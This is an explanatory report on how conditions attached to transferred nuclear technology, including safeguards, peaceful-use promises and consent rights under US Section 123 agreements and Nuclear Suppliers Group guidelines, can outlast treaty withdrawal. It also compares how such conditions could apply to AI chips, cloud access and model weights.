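# Conditions on transferred technology that outlast the supplier relationship

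## How a condition can follow an item instead of a membership

Governments and companies that supply sensitive technology often attach conditions to it. For example, a recipient may have to use a reactor only for peaceful purposes, get permission before reselling chips, or agree not to pass a missile to a third country. An item-based condition binds a recipient because it holds a supplied item or something made with it, so the condition can continue after the recipient withdraws from an agreement, or after the agreement expires or is terminated. Most international duties instead bind a state because it belongs to an agreement, and they end when the state leaves. The most developed item-based conditions are in nuclear trade. Arms exporters and export-control agencies use their own versions, and some proposals for governing artificial intelligence now borrow from the nuclear model.

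The safeguards on a research reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea are an example of a condition that follows an item instead of a membership. The Soviet Union supplied the reactor and, as Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010) recount, wanted it under safeguards, the accounting, inspection and surveillance with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material and facilities stay in peaceful use. North Korea accepted them in an agreement with the IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977* (1977). It promised not to use the reactor for nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosives or any military purpose. The promise also covered the nuclear material that the Soviet Union sent for the reactor and any nuclear material that North Korea produced, processed or used with the reactor or the supplied material. The agreement has no expiry date or withdrawal clause. It runs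 until safeguards have ended on the reactor and on all that material. Safeguards on the reactor end when the IAEA determines that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity.

North Korea later took on a duty that depended on membership. In 1985 it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), apparently because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply two further reactors. The safeguards agreement that followed, the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), covered all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, far more than one reactor and its products. But it remains in force only "as long as" North Korea is a party to the NPT. It also suspended safeguards under older agreements while it was in force. The older agreement on the Yongbyon reactor therefore became dormant but did not end, and the IAEA recorded the suspension in an amended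 notice of *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977* (1992).

According to the chronology in Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, suspended the announcement that June and completed its exit in January 2003. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, argues that the 1992 agreement lapsed when North Korea left the NPT and that the 1977 agreement should legally have revived, though it "remains dormant" in practice. Carlson ran Australia's safeguards office for 21 years, but this is his reading, and the IAEA's current factsheet, *Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, lists only the 1992 agreement. The difference matters less for the reactor itself, which the 1977 agreement should cover again if the withdrawal took effect and the 1992 agreement still covers if it did not. Because North Korea made its 1977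 promise to the IAEA, the promise did not depend on the survival of the Soviet Union.

None of this gave inspectors access to the reactor again. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002. It let them return in 2007 to monitor a freeze on other plants, but not to apply safeguards to the research reactor, and in 2009 it ended all cooperation. Its government holds that no non-proliferation treaty binds it, as BusinessWorld reported in *North Korea not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (2026). The 1977 text allows the IAEA's governing board to demand a remedy and then take further measures under the agency's statute, but it gives the board no physical control over the reactor. Whether a duty survives in law is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can still observe compliance and what the supplier can do about a breach, and in North Korea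 the three answers differ sharply.

### The nuclear background

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use modestly enriched uranium, though some run on natural uranium. Weapons material requires much higher enrichment. In any uranium-fuelled reactor, part of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* explains that enrichment and reprocessing worry suppliers because the same technology can be used for both energy production and weapons.

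This is why the 1977 promise covers more than the reactor. A promise about the reactor alone would have left out the plutonium, which can be used in weapons. The text includes "subsequent generations" of material, so if North Korea loaded plutonium from the reactor into another reactor, the material that came out would also fall under the promise. Any other nuclear facility, whoever built it, also enters the IAEA's inventory for as long as it handles listed material. The agreement measures material in "effective kilograms", which roughly track its usefulness for weapons. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more counts at its weight times the square of its enrichment, so one kilogram at 90 per cent counts as 0.81 effective kilograms, while a hundred kilograms at 3 per cent count as 0.09.

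The NPT binds states through membership. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, and the other members undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. A member can leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*, a Business Today report on a withdrawal bill before Iran's parliament, describes this clause.

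### Four ways to bind a holder

A promise between governments binds the recipient state and, through that state's law, its companies and laboratories. The supplier state can invoke it, and so can the IAEA if the recipient made the promise to the agency. Item-specific agreements are now rare. Three states had one in force in 2021, according to the IAEA's safeguards statement for that year, and Carlson names India, Israel and Pakistan.

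Whether an intergovernmental promise survives exit depends on how it is drafted. Under Article 70 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the end of a treaty releases the parties from further performance, unless they have provided otherwise, but does not affect rights and obligations already created by carrying it out. A supplier could argue that delivery created a lasting duty on the delivered item. The recipient could reply that peaceful use is further performance, from which exit releases it. Drafters can avoid this argument with a survival clause, which keeps named duties in force after exit, or with a separate agreement that lasts as long as the item does. US nuclear exporters need one or the other because US law requires safeguards in perpetuity on what the United States supplies, while most of the partnerships listed in the U.S. Department of Energy's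 *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* have an expiry date.

If a treaty does not involve a transfer, there is no item for its duties to follow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their own nuclear forces, as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI development. Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Neither had received its missiles from the other, so no supplier's conditions would have bound a state after it left. An AI agreement modelled on that treaty would have the same gap unless the parties tied some of its duties to chips or other transferred goods.

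A supplier government can also claim authority under its own export law over an item wherever it travels, so that a holder abroad needs its permission to sell the item on, whether or not the holder ever agreed. The claim doesn't depend on treaty membership, so it survives withdrawal from a treaty. It is weaker when other governments reject it. In June 1982 the United States extended its controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign companies, including some that used American technical data exported years earlier. The European Community (1982) called this unlawful. "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", it argued, and possession of American goods gave the United States no authority over a European company in Europe. French, British, Italian and German companies defied the ban. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the United States then barred exports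 of American oil and gas equipment and technology to them. That penalty does much less harm to a company that already has everything it wants than to one that needs the next shipment.

A private contract or licence binds the party that accepts it but usually not a later buyer who never signed, so suppliers ask each buyer to impose the same terms on the next. The supplier enforces the contract in court or arbitration, and the threat of this is useful against a company with assets within reach but weak against a hostile state. A state's exit from a treaty need not affect the contract, but the buyer's duties end with the contract unless a clause keeps specific ones in force. Private and public duties are not always clearly separate. Since the early 1950s, US rules had required any foreign sale or licence of American technology to include a clause in which the buyer accepted US rules on resale,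 according to a second report that October by the Congressional Research Service (1982). The European Community also objected to this, calling it a misuse of freedom of contract to get round the limits that international law sets on jurisdiction. With AI models, it is also uncertain what legal right in the model a licensor has to license.

A technical limit built into an item applies to anyone who has the item, even a thief, and does not depend on a promise. One design for AI chips is an operating licence, a digital permission that someone must keep renewing for the chip to work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses combining such licences with firmware updates and better chip security, so that chips already made could run AI models but not train them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*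 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility of hardware locks that need the approval of several parties. These locks could disable the chips of a state that leaves the agreement.

Whoever controls the keys enforces such a limit for as long as the hardware resists tampering. That resistance is hard to maintain when a government has the chips in its own buildings and years to work on them. Scher and colleagues treat tamper-resistant mechanisms as something states would still have to develop. At first they rely on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, but a departing state can send inspectors home, as North Korea did.

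### Chips, cloud access and weights

AI chips are durable, specialised processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Once a buyer has a chip, the seller can enforce the terms only by getting it back, disabling it or persuading the buyer to comply. With cloud access, the customer sends work to machines that the provider owns, and the provider can end access by closing the account. Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the program that runs them, make up a trained model. They are stored in files that can be copied. Current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher and colleagues. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

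Chips most resemble nuclear goods. They are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them, so Scher and colleagues consider limits on training practical to verify. They estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to states that do not comply with international safeguards. This would give them leverage over future deliveries, but a member that had already stocked up could leave and keep its chips. Any duty on those chips would therefore need a basis other than membership, as the duty on the Yongbyon reactor had in 1977. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that shared export controls on chips appear difficult to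 make robust to a country that later decides to break the agreement.

### What decides whether a condition can last

A condition cannot be enforced on an item that nobody can find, however the condition is worded. The kinds of supply differ in six properties that affect how long a condition can last.

| | Nuclear material and reactors | AI chips | Cloud access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
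| Can others count it? | Yes, within measurement error | Yes, unit by unit | The provider can meter it | Not once copies circulate |
| Can the holder copy it? | No, but a reactor produces plutonium | No | No | Yes, exactly and almost for free |
| Can the holder hide it? | In small amounts | In small numbers | Not the machines, which the provider runs | Easily |
| Can the holder make it without the supplier? | Some states can | Very few can | Only with chips of its own | Only with chips, data and expertise |
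| How fast does it lose value? | Slowly | Over years | When access stops | As better models appear |
| Does it need upkeep? | Reactors need fuel and parts | Power, cooling and spares | Constantly | The file needs almost none |

Counting matters because a shortage is often the earliest sign of a breach. Counts are imperfect even for nuclear material, and the 1992 agreement with North Korea requires the IAEA to state how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area and how accurate that figure is. Chips are easier to count because each is a separate unit whose location the owner can register. Counting doesn't work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place and creates no shortage.

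Large holdings of chips can be detected by their size and power use, though perhaps less easily in future. Scher and colleagues point out that more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to conceal, because the same work would use less electricity.

A recipient can weaken an item-based condition without breaching it by producing its own equipment. The 1977 promise applied to the Soviet reactor and its products. It did not by itself extend to the 5-megawatt reactor that North Korea built at the same site, which was among the plants that negotiators had to cover in the freezes of 1994 and 2007. The 1992 agreement did cover that reactor, because it applied to everything nuclear in peaceful use. An item-based duty is thus narrower but more likely to survive exit, and its narrowness matters more as the recipient learns to do without the supplier.

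Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so conditions on it need to be close to permanent. Chips improve so quickly that a condition lasting several years might cover most of the time a given chip matters at the frontier. But this rapid improvement also weakens the supplier's threat to disable old chips, because a recipient who can obtain newer ones elsewhere has less to lose.

A recipient's need for upkeep can give the supplier leverage that outlasts their relationship and does not depend on law. The supplier can refuse to provide fuel, spare parts or software updates, which gives it leverage if the recipient has no other source. The holder of a weights file needs nothing more from the developer who released it, but does need chips to run the model. A condition on chips may therefore limit the model's use even when no condition on the file could.

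## Permanent conditions in US nuclear cooperation agreements

Before the United States can export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel, it needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the buyer's government that meets Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress, explain that such an agreement sets the terms for trade but does not guarantee any. Most of these agreements run for thirty years. The plutonium in the spent fuel lasts far longer, so the drafters have to decide which of the partner's obligations will continue after the agreement ends.

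### Nine requirements and one stated duration

Section 123(a) sets nine requirements for the text of an agreement, and only paragraph (1) has an explicit duration. The partner must guarantee safeguards on all the nuclear material and equipment it receives, and on any special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) that it uses in them or produces with them. The guarantee lasts as long as the partner has jurisdiction or control over the item, "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement", even if one side terminates or suspends the agreement.

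Paragraph (2) covers far more material, but only as a condition of continued American supply. It requires a partner that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Once supply stops, the condition has no further effect. The NPT may still oblige a former partner to accept these safeguards, but only while it remains a party to the treaty.

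Five other guarantees have no stated duration. The partner promises not to use supplied items or their products for nuclear explosives or any military purpose (3), not to pass them to unauthorised persons or out of its jurisdiction without American consent (5), and to protect the material physically (6). It needs American approval before it reprocesses or enriches the material, or alters the more sensitive kinds in any other way (7). It may store plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 per cent only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance (8). Paragraph (9) extends all the requirements to material that the partner produces and plants that it builds with supplied sensitive technology.

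Congress wrote a duration into paragraph (1) and into none of the others, which suggests that it left the duration of these guarantees to the negotiators. The guarantees could arguably be read as permanent too, because a flat promise never to use material for a bomb has no end date. The statute binds only the US government, so the partner's obligations after exit depend on the treaty it signed. If that treaty has no survival clause, the two governments are left arguing over "further performance" under the Vienna Convention.

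Paragraph (4) requires that the United States have the right to demand the return of supplied items, and of any special nuclear material the partner produced with them, if the partner detonates a nuclear device or "terminates or abrogates" an agreement for IAEA safeguards. Neither leaving the cooperation agreement nor its expiry triggers this right. There is some doubt about whether withdrawing from the NPT would, since the partner could argue that its safeguards agreement lapsed under its own terms rather than being terminated. Agreements with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states need not include a right of return.

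The president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements, but Congress must then pass a joint resolution approving the agreement before it can take effect. An ordinary agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. Kerr and Nikitin list no exempted agreement among those in force, although a separate 2006 law excused cooperation with India from some of the Act's requirements.

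### What three agreements keep in force

Negotiators went further than paragraph (1) requires in the US agreements with the United Kingdom, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) and Russia. The British text is the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018). The Euratom text, signed in 1995 and 1996, is the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). The Russian text, from 2008, is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*.

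| Duty or right | Duration in Section 123(a) | After the UK agreement ends | After the Euratom agreement ends | After the Russian agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | While the partner holds the item | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Peaceful use | Not stated | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Physical protection | Not stated | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Limits on retransfer | Not stated | Continue | Continue | Continue |
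| Limits on reprocessing and enrichment | Not stated | Continue | Joint decision or arbitration | Continue |
| Limits on storage | Not stated | Continue | Joint decision or arbitration | Continue |
| Right of return | Not stated | Not among the surviving articles | Survives only in special cases | The agreement has none |

The British and Russian agreements preserve the supplier's consent rights after exit, although the statute does not expressly require it. In the British agreement, the surviving articles apply for as long as any covered item remains in the territory of either party or under its control. Coverage of material can end early if the two governments agree in writing that the material is unusable for relevant nuclear work or practically irrecoverable. The Russian clause has a similar exception but does not require a joint written finding, so one side could claim on its own that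 material was beyond recovery.

The United States accepted weaker terms in its agreement with Euratom. Safeguards, peaceful use, physical protection and the limits on retransfer continue automatically after termination. The parties must start talks within a month of a notice of termination and try to decide jointly which conditions on enrichment, reprocessing, alteration and storage continue. If they cannot agree, three arbitrators decide under international law, in particular the Vienna Convention. If the arbitrators find that the disputed conditions have lapsed, either party may demand the return of the items concerned in exchange for compensation.

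The agreement also stays in force until the parties or the arbitrators have decided, whatever date the notice gave. A party therefore cannot escape the reprocessing conditions by stalling, and if it wins the arbitration it may have to return the material. The American position is still weaker than in the British agreement, where the conditions continue without anyone having to win an arbitration. European industry had a great deal at stake, because a permanent American veto would have applied to material from US-supplied fuel at the reprocessing plants at La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain. The 1995 agreement lists their capacities as 1,600 and 2,700 tonnes a year respectively.

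#### Checking compliance after exit

The agreements differ more in what the supplier could observe. Under the British agreement, if IAEA safeguards stop, the parties must arrange an acceptable alternative. In the meantime, each may examine the design of relevant facilities, demand records, and send inspectors with access to every place and all data needed to account for the material. The host government may object to particular inspectors but may not refuse them unreasonably. The survival clause also keeps in force the attached minute that contains these rights, so the United States would have a legal basis for its own inspections even after both the agreement and IAEA safeguards had ended.

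The Russian agreement has no equivalent. Its safeguards article places supplied material under Russia's agreement with the IAEA "to the extent applicable", and the parties add that the material need not be in a facility eligible for IAEA inspection. Each side must keep accounts and report its inventories on request. If IAEA safeguards stopped operating, the two governments would have to negotiate a substitute. The safeguards duty would continue in full after exit, but the United States might have only Russia's own figures as evidence of compliance.

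#### Demanding items back

The right of return in the British agreement applies if a party detonates a nuclear device using supplied items or their products, or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement without an agreed replacement. The article granting this right is not among those that survive termination, so on an ordinary reading it expires with the agreement. A partner with the same terms could give the required year's notice, wait for the agreement to end and then abandon IAEA safeguards. That would breach the surviving safeguards article, but the United States would no longer have an express right to demand the items back. The return article covers acts "at any time following entry into force", which could include the years after termination, but this is weak support for a continuing right because the parties listed the surviving articles and omitted that one.

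Using the right to demand the material's return would be slow. Under both the British and Euratom agreements, the parties must first consult and then agree on how much material to return. The supplier must pay fair market value for it, after removal under the British agreement and before removal under the Euratom agreement, which also requires the supplier to cover costs resulting from removal. Neither agreement gives the supplier a way to collect the material itself, so its return would depend on the cooperation of a government that had just tested a weapon or expelled inspectors.

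Some agreements broaden the US right to demand the return of supplied items. In the agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which entered into force in 2009, the Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on their territory. If they do either, the United States may end cooperation and demand its items back, according to Kerr and Nikitin. The right therefore covers a move towards weapons capability well before any test, even if the Emirates use only uranium and equipment from elsewhere.

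### How consent works in practice

The US energy secretary consents to later acts with supplied material, such as reprocessing, through a "subsequent arrangement" under Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the secretary publishes a finding that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", and the arrangement can take effect no sooner than 15 days later. For reprocessing, the secretary must also report the reasons to two congressional committees and wait for 15 days of continuous session.

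The test for US approval is stricter for a plant that had not reprocessed power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978. The secretaries of state and energy must judge that approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to whether the United States would have warning of a diversion well before the recipient could turn the material into a bomb. For older plants, the energy secretary need only "attempt to ensure" such warning.

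Japan was the first country to go through this procedure. In August 1978 the Department of Energy told Congress that Japan wanted to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing, and the United States approved the transfer. Similar requests followed one by one for a decade. In 1988 the two governments revised their cooperation agreement, and the United States gave thirty years' advance consent to transfers of Japanese spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing and to the shipment of the separated plutonium back to Japan by sea.

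India has a narrower form of advance consent. Its 2008 agreement allows it to reprocess US-supplied material and the products of US-supplied items if it first builds a new national reprocessing facility under IAEA safeguards. In July 2010 the two governments signed an arrangement with procedures for two such plants, including visits by US officials to look at physical protection. India can reprocess this material in any additional plant only if the United States approves a new arrangement and submits it to Congress.

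South Korea sought advance consent to enrichment and reprocessing in talks over its own agreement but could not obtain it (Kim 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium Enrichment*). The United States has therefore used the same statutory right to give one ally decades of certainty and to deny it to another.

#### Does long advance consent give the right away?

The thirty-year consent given to Japan was controversial, although Congress did not block it. The main worry about such a grant is that it weakens the supplier's consent right when circumstances change, which is when the right is most valuable. A supplier that decides case by case can refuse a shipment after a coup or an unexplained gap in the nuclear material accounts, while one that has already consented for thirty years must find grounds to withdraw its consent.

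The Euratom agreement makes it hard for the United States to suspend reprocessing. A party can add a reprocessing plant to its approved list by notifying the other party and confirming that safeguards and physical protection are in place. The other party may only acknowledge the notice. To suspend reprocessing, the US president must personally find objective evidence of a serious security threat or a significant increase in proliferation risk. The evidence must also be as grave as the events on an agreed list, such as a nuclear test by a non-nuclear-weapon member state or a material violation of the NPT.

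While US consent lasts, a listed European plant can reprocess material covered by the Euratom agreement without further US approval, and the United States can suspend that consent only for an exceptional reason. It must first consult at cabinet level, and the suspension may last no longer than the danger requires. The president may not suspend consent because of a disagreement over fuel policy. If the United States suspends consent on lesser grounds, Euratom may terminate the agreement.

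The case for advance consent is largely commercial, but it also concerns control of the fuel. A power company that signs reprocessing contracts and builds storage needs to know years ahead what it may do with its fuel. If approval for each shipment depends on current politics in Washington, the company has a reason to buy from a supplier that imposes fewer conditions. If it does, the United States can't set conditions on that fuel. Long-term consent can also include conditions. For example, the United States obtained safeguards on India's new reprocessing plants in return for consent, and it kept the right to decide on any plant after the first two.

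Whether the right survives therefore depends less on how long the consent lasts than on the power to suspend it and on how plants can be added to the approved list. By these measures, the United States kept much more control over India than over Euratom.

Advance consent also changes which controls remain after an agreement ends. In the British agreement, the article that requires consent to reprocessing also contains the parties' consent for listed plants, and the whole article continues after termination. Britain could therefore go on reprocessing American material at those plants. The United States could still veto activities the consent does not cover, such as reprocessing at an unlisted plant or enriching uranium above 20 per cent.

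### Adding conditions to earlier supplies

Congress wrote much of this system in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, when American reactors and fuel were already abroad under older agreements. A US statute could set requirements for future agreements but could not rewrite existing ones with other governments. Congress therefore also put conditions on export licences, which every new shipment needed.

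Under the licensing criteria that Kerr and Nikitin list, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that IAEA safeguards apply to the proposed export and to material and facilities the United States exported earlier. A recipient that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state must have safeguards on all its nuclear material. It must also accept American approval rights over reprocessing and retransfer. The president can override a refusal, subject to review by Congress. Unless the president did so, a government with an old agreement had to accept the new terms or go without new American fuel. This put strong pressure on the government only if it had no other supplier.

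New agreements took longer. Japan's revised agreement entered into force ten years after the 1978 Act, and the Euratom parties did not sign theirs until 1995. Even the 1995 agreement did not fully apply the new terms to everything the United States had already delivered. It covered nuclear material from the earlier agreements, but it covered older equipment only to the extent that those agreements had. If the 1995 agreement ends without a joint decision on reprocessing and storage, the older material will again be subject to whatever terms the earlier agreements set. Europe was more willing to accept stricter terms for future trade than permanent new controls on material it already had.

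The United States supplied the Tarapur nuclear plant in India under a 1963 agreement that expired in 1993, and the present US-India agreement did not enter into force until December 2008. The 1978 Act required a lasting safeguards guarantee in new agreements but did not add one to the 1963 agreement. During the fifteen-year gap, any duty India owed the United States on the Tarapur fuel had to come from the 1963 text, the general law of treaties or a new promise. The 1978 licensing criteria also left the United States with less to bargain with. They barred new American fuel for the plant unless the president overrode them, because India has never accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material.

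Britain's departure from Euratom raised a different problem. American nuclear material in Britain had been supplied under the US agreement with Euratom, and Euratom owed the duties attached to it. When Britain left, the material passed out of Euratom's jurisdiction without moving. The British and American governments avoided a dispute over who owed those duties by drawing up a joint inventory and treating everything on it as if it had been transferred under their own new agreement, which entered into force on 31 December 2020. This worked because both governments wanted the conditions to continue, but a survival clause must also work when one of them does not.

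### Renewals and expiries in 2026

The September 2026 edition of Kerr and Nikitin's primer lists 25 partners with active agreements. The Euratom agreement's initial thirty-year term ended on 12 April 2026, after which it was to continue for five years unless a party had given six months' notice. The primer still lists it as active, so the next ordinary opportunity to leave is April 2031. Argentina's agreement ends in October 2027 unless the two governments extend it. The agreements with Ukraine and Kazakhstan end in 2029 and have no renewal clause, so each would need a new agreement and a new review by Congress.

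The newest agreement, between the United States and Saudi Arabia, is not yet in force. The two countries signed it on 22 July 2026, together with a separate bilateral safeguards agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation With the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that it went to Congress for 90 days of review. The day after the signing, President Trump added the condition that Saudi Arabia must first normalise relations with Israel.

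Kim reports that the United States may allow uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, depending on a two-year joint study. The United Arab Emirates gave up that option. If Saudi Arabia had its own enrichment plant, it would depend less on American fuel, so the survival clauses would matter more.

South Africa's agreement entered into force in December 1997 for 25 years and expired on 4 December 2022, while the two governments were still negotiating a replacement, according to the South African Department of Mineral Resources and Energy's *Mineral Resources and Energy on expiry of South Africa and USA Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. By the end of January 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had suspended a licence that allowed Westinghouse, an American nuclear company, to export components to Sweden for assembly into fuel for South Africa's Koeberg power plant, World Nuclear News reported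 in *'No crisis' for Koeberg fuel supply as South Africa continues loadshedding*. South Africa's energy department said the plant faced no immediate crisis.

The duties on earlier supplies should have continued through the gap. The White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (2022) had told Congress that the 1995 text contained every provision that Section 123(a) requires, which include the lasting safeguards guarantee. Nobody had reason to test that guarantee, because South Africa remained in the NPT, with IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, and wanted more American fuel. The lapse showed how quickly the United States can stop supplying a partner, but it is poor evidence of how well the surviving duties would hold if a partner wanted to be rid of them.

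A four-year extension then restored the agreement. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer gave the agreement's end date as 4 December 2026. The September 2026 edition omits South Africa from both its table of agreements and its list of active partners, without explaining why. Unless another extension or a new agreement is in force by December, American companies will again have no legal basis for supplying Koeberg with fuel, but South Africa's safeguards guarantee will still cover any American material and equipment it holds.

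## Supplier-group conditions and safeguards that survive treaty exit

The United States can write lasting conditions into its own agreements, but a buyer that dislikes them may look for another supplier. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), including the United States, Russia, China and France, have narrowed that choice by agreeing on minimum conditions for nuclear exports. The group began meeting in London in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device.

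### How guidelines come to bind a recipient

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets its conditions in guidelines rather than a treaty. The group describes how it works in a paper circulated by the IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The guidelines have no legal force of their own, and each government applies them through its national law. The group has no formal secretariat and takes no collective decisions on export licences. The first guidelines reached the IAEA in similar letters from the Soviet Union, the United States, France and other governments, all dated 11 January 1978, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). In the United States, the Department of Energy regulates transfers of nuclear technology and assistance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses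 equipment and material, and the Commerce Department handles goods that also have non-nuclear uses, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

A recipient owes nothing to the supplier group. Its duties come from the assurances it gave to the supplying government, and only that government can demand that it keep them. If a country breaks a promise to Russia, France can stop its own exports to that country but has no claim under the promise.

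Suppliers have one binding duty, which comes from the NPT. The treaty forbids its members to provide nuclear material or specially designed nuclear equipment to any state it does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, unless the material involved is under safeguards. The Zangger Committee, an informal group of 39 NPT members, interprets this rule, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) sets out its conditions. If the buyer is outside the NPT, the supplier must ensure that the material will not go into nuclear explosives and that IAEA safeguards will apply to it and to the supplied equipment. If the buyer is an NPT member, the only condition concerns re-export.

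That makes sense at the time of sale, because NPT membership already imposes the other two duties. But a buyer that leaves the treaty ten years later may have a reactor for which it never made the supplier a separate promise. The NSG's assurances partly fill this gap.

### What the recipient promises

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) sets out the current conditions. These apply to a "trigger list" of nuclear materials, specially designed equipment and related technology. The list is so named because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country.

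The NSG's wording of the peaceful-use promise excludes any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. This is narrower than North Korea's 1977 promise, which excluded every military purpose. A recipient that fuelled a submarine reactor with supplied uranium would break the 1977 promise but not the NSG's.

On safeguards, a supplier should export only to a country with an IAEA agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear material. The group adopted this rule in 1992. It allows an exception for transfers essential to the safety of existing plants, and a separate decision in 2008 allowed exports to India's safeguarded civilian plants. The recipient must also give assurances about what happens if those safeguards stop:

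- If its IAEA agreement is terminated, it will bring into force another one that covers the supplied items and anything it processed, produced or used in connection with them.
- If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards, the recipient and the supplier should work out other ways to verify peaceful use. A recipient that rejects these should let the supplier take back the supplied items and those derived from them.

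Both assurances are recent compared with the lifespan of a nuclear plant. The group agreed on fall-back safeguards at its 2005 meeting in Oslo, and the covering note to a later edition of the guidelines, which the IAEA circulated, records that governments had added text to the paragraph on safeguards. A country that bought a reactor in the 1980s gave no such promise under the guidelines, although its supplier may have asked for one independently. The wording has since been stable, and the same two assurances appear in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016).

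Both assurances are weak because they depend on the recipient's cooperation after it has left the treaty. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) explains that the agency cannot apply safeguards in a country without that country's consent, recorded in a specific agreement. A government that had just left the NPT to escape inspection would therefore have to sign a new inspection agreement. If it refused, it would break its promise to the supplier, but the IAEA would have no agreement under which to send inspectors. The take-back assurance is also less detailed than the American right of return, with no rules on price, timing or how much material must go back.

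The new holder of a retransferred item must give the same assurances as the first. This rule also covers listed items that come out of a supplied facility or that the recipient makes using supplied equipment or technology. The supplier must also consent to retransfers of the most sensitive goods, which include enrichment and reprocessing plants, weapons-usable material and heavy water (which lets a reactor run on natural uranium). Consent is also necessary for any listed item if the country sending it on does not require comprehensive safeguards from its own customers. The guidelines set no end date for these assurances, so whether they survive treaty exit depends on how the supplier and recipient put them in writing.

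Supplier-group conditions on reprocessing are much looser than those in American agreements. Suppliers are asked to require mutual agreement on reprocessing, storage and use of weapons-usable material "whenever appropriate and practicable", so a supplier keen to win a contract can judge the requirement inappropriate or impracticable and leave it out.

### Perpetual safeguards on the most sensitive plants

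An enrichment plant can produce weapons material and makes its owner less dependent on foreign fuel, yet suppliers were slow to agree on firm conditions for transfers. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.6/Part 1* (2003) does little more than call for restraint and for encouraging recipients to accept alternatives to purely national plants. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011) lists criteria that every recipient of enrichment or reprocessing technology must meet.

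One supplier-group condition is an intergovernmental agreement with the supplier that includes "effective safeguards in perpetuity" and assurances on non-explosive use and retransfer. The recipient must also be an NPT member in full compliance with the treaty and must not be under IAEA scrutiny for a serious breach of safeguards. It should also have accepted either an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA access to more information and places than a basic safeguards agreement does, or an interim regional arrangement that the IAEA's governing board has approved.

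The demand for perpetual safeguards leaves open who would carry them out after a state leaves the treaty. The IAEA would need an agreement that still applies, while the supplier would need inspection rights in its intergovernmental agreement, like those in the American agreement with Britain. The guidelines do not require either the continuing agreement or the inspection rights.

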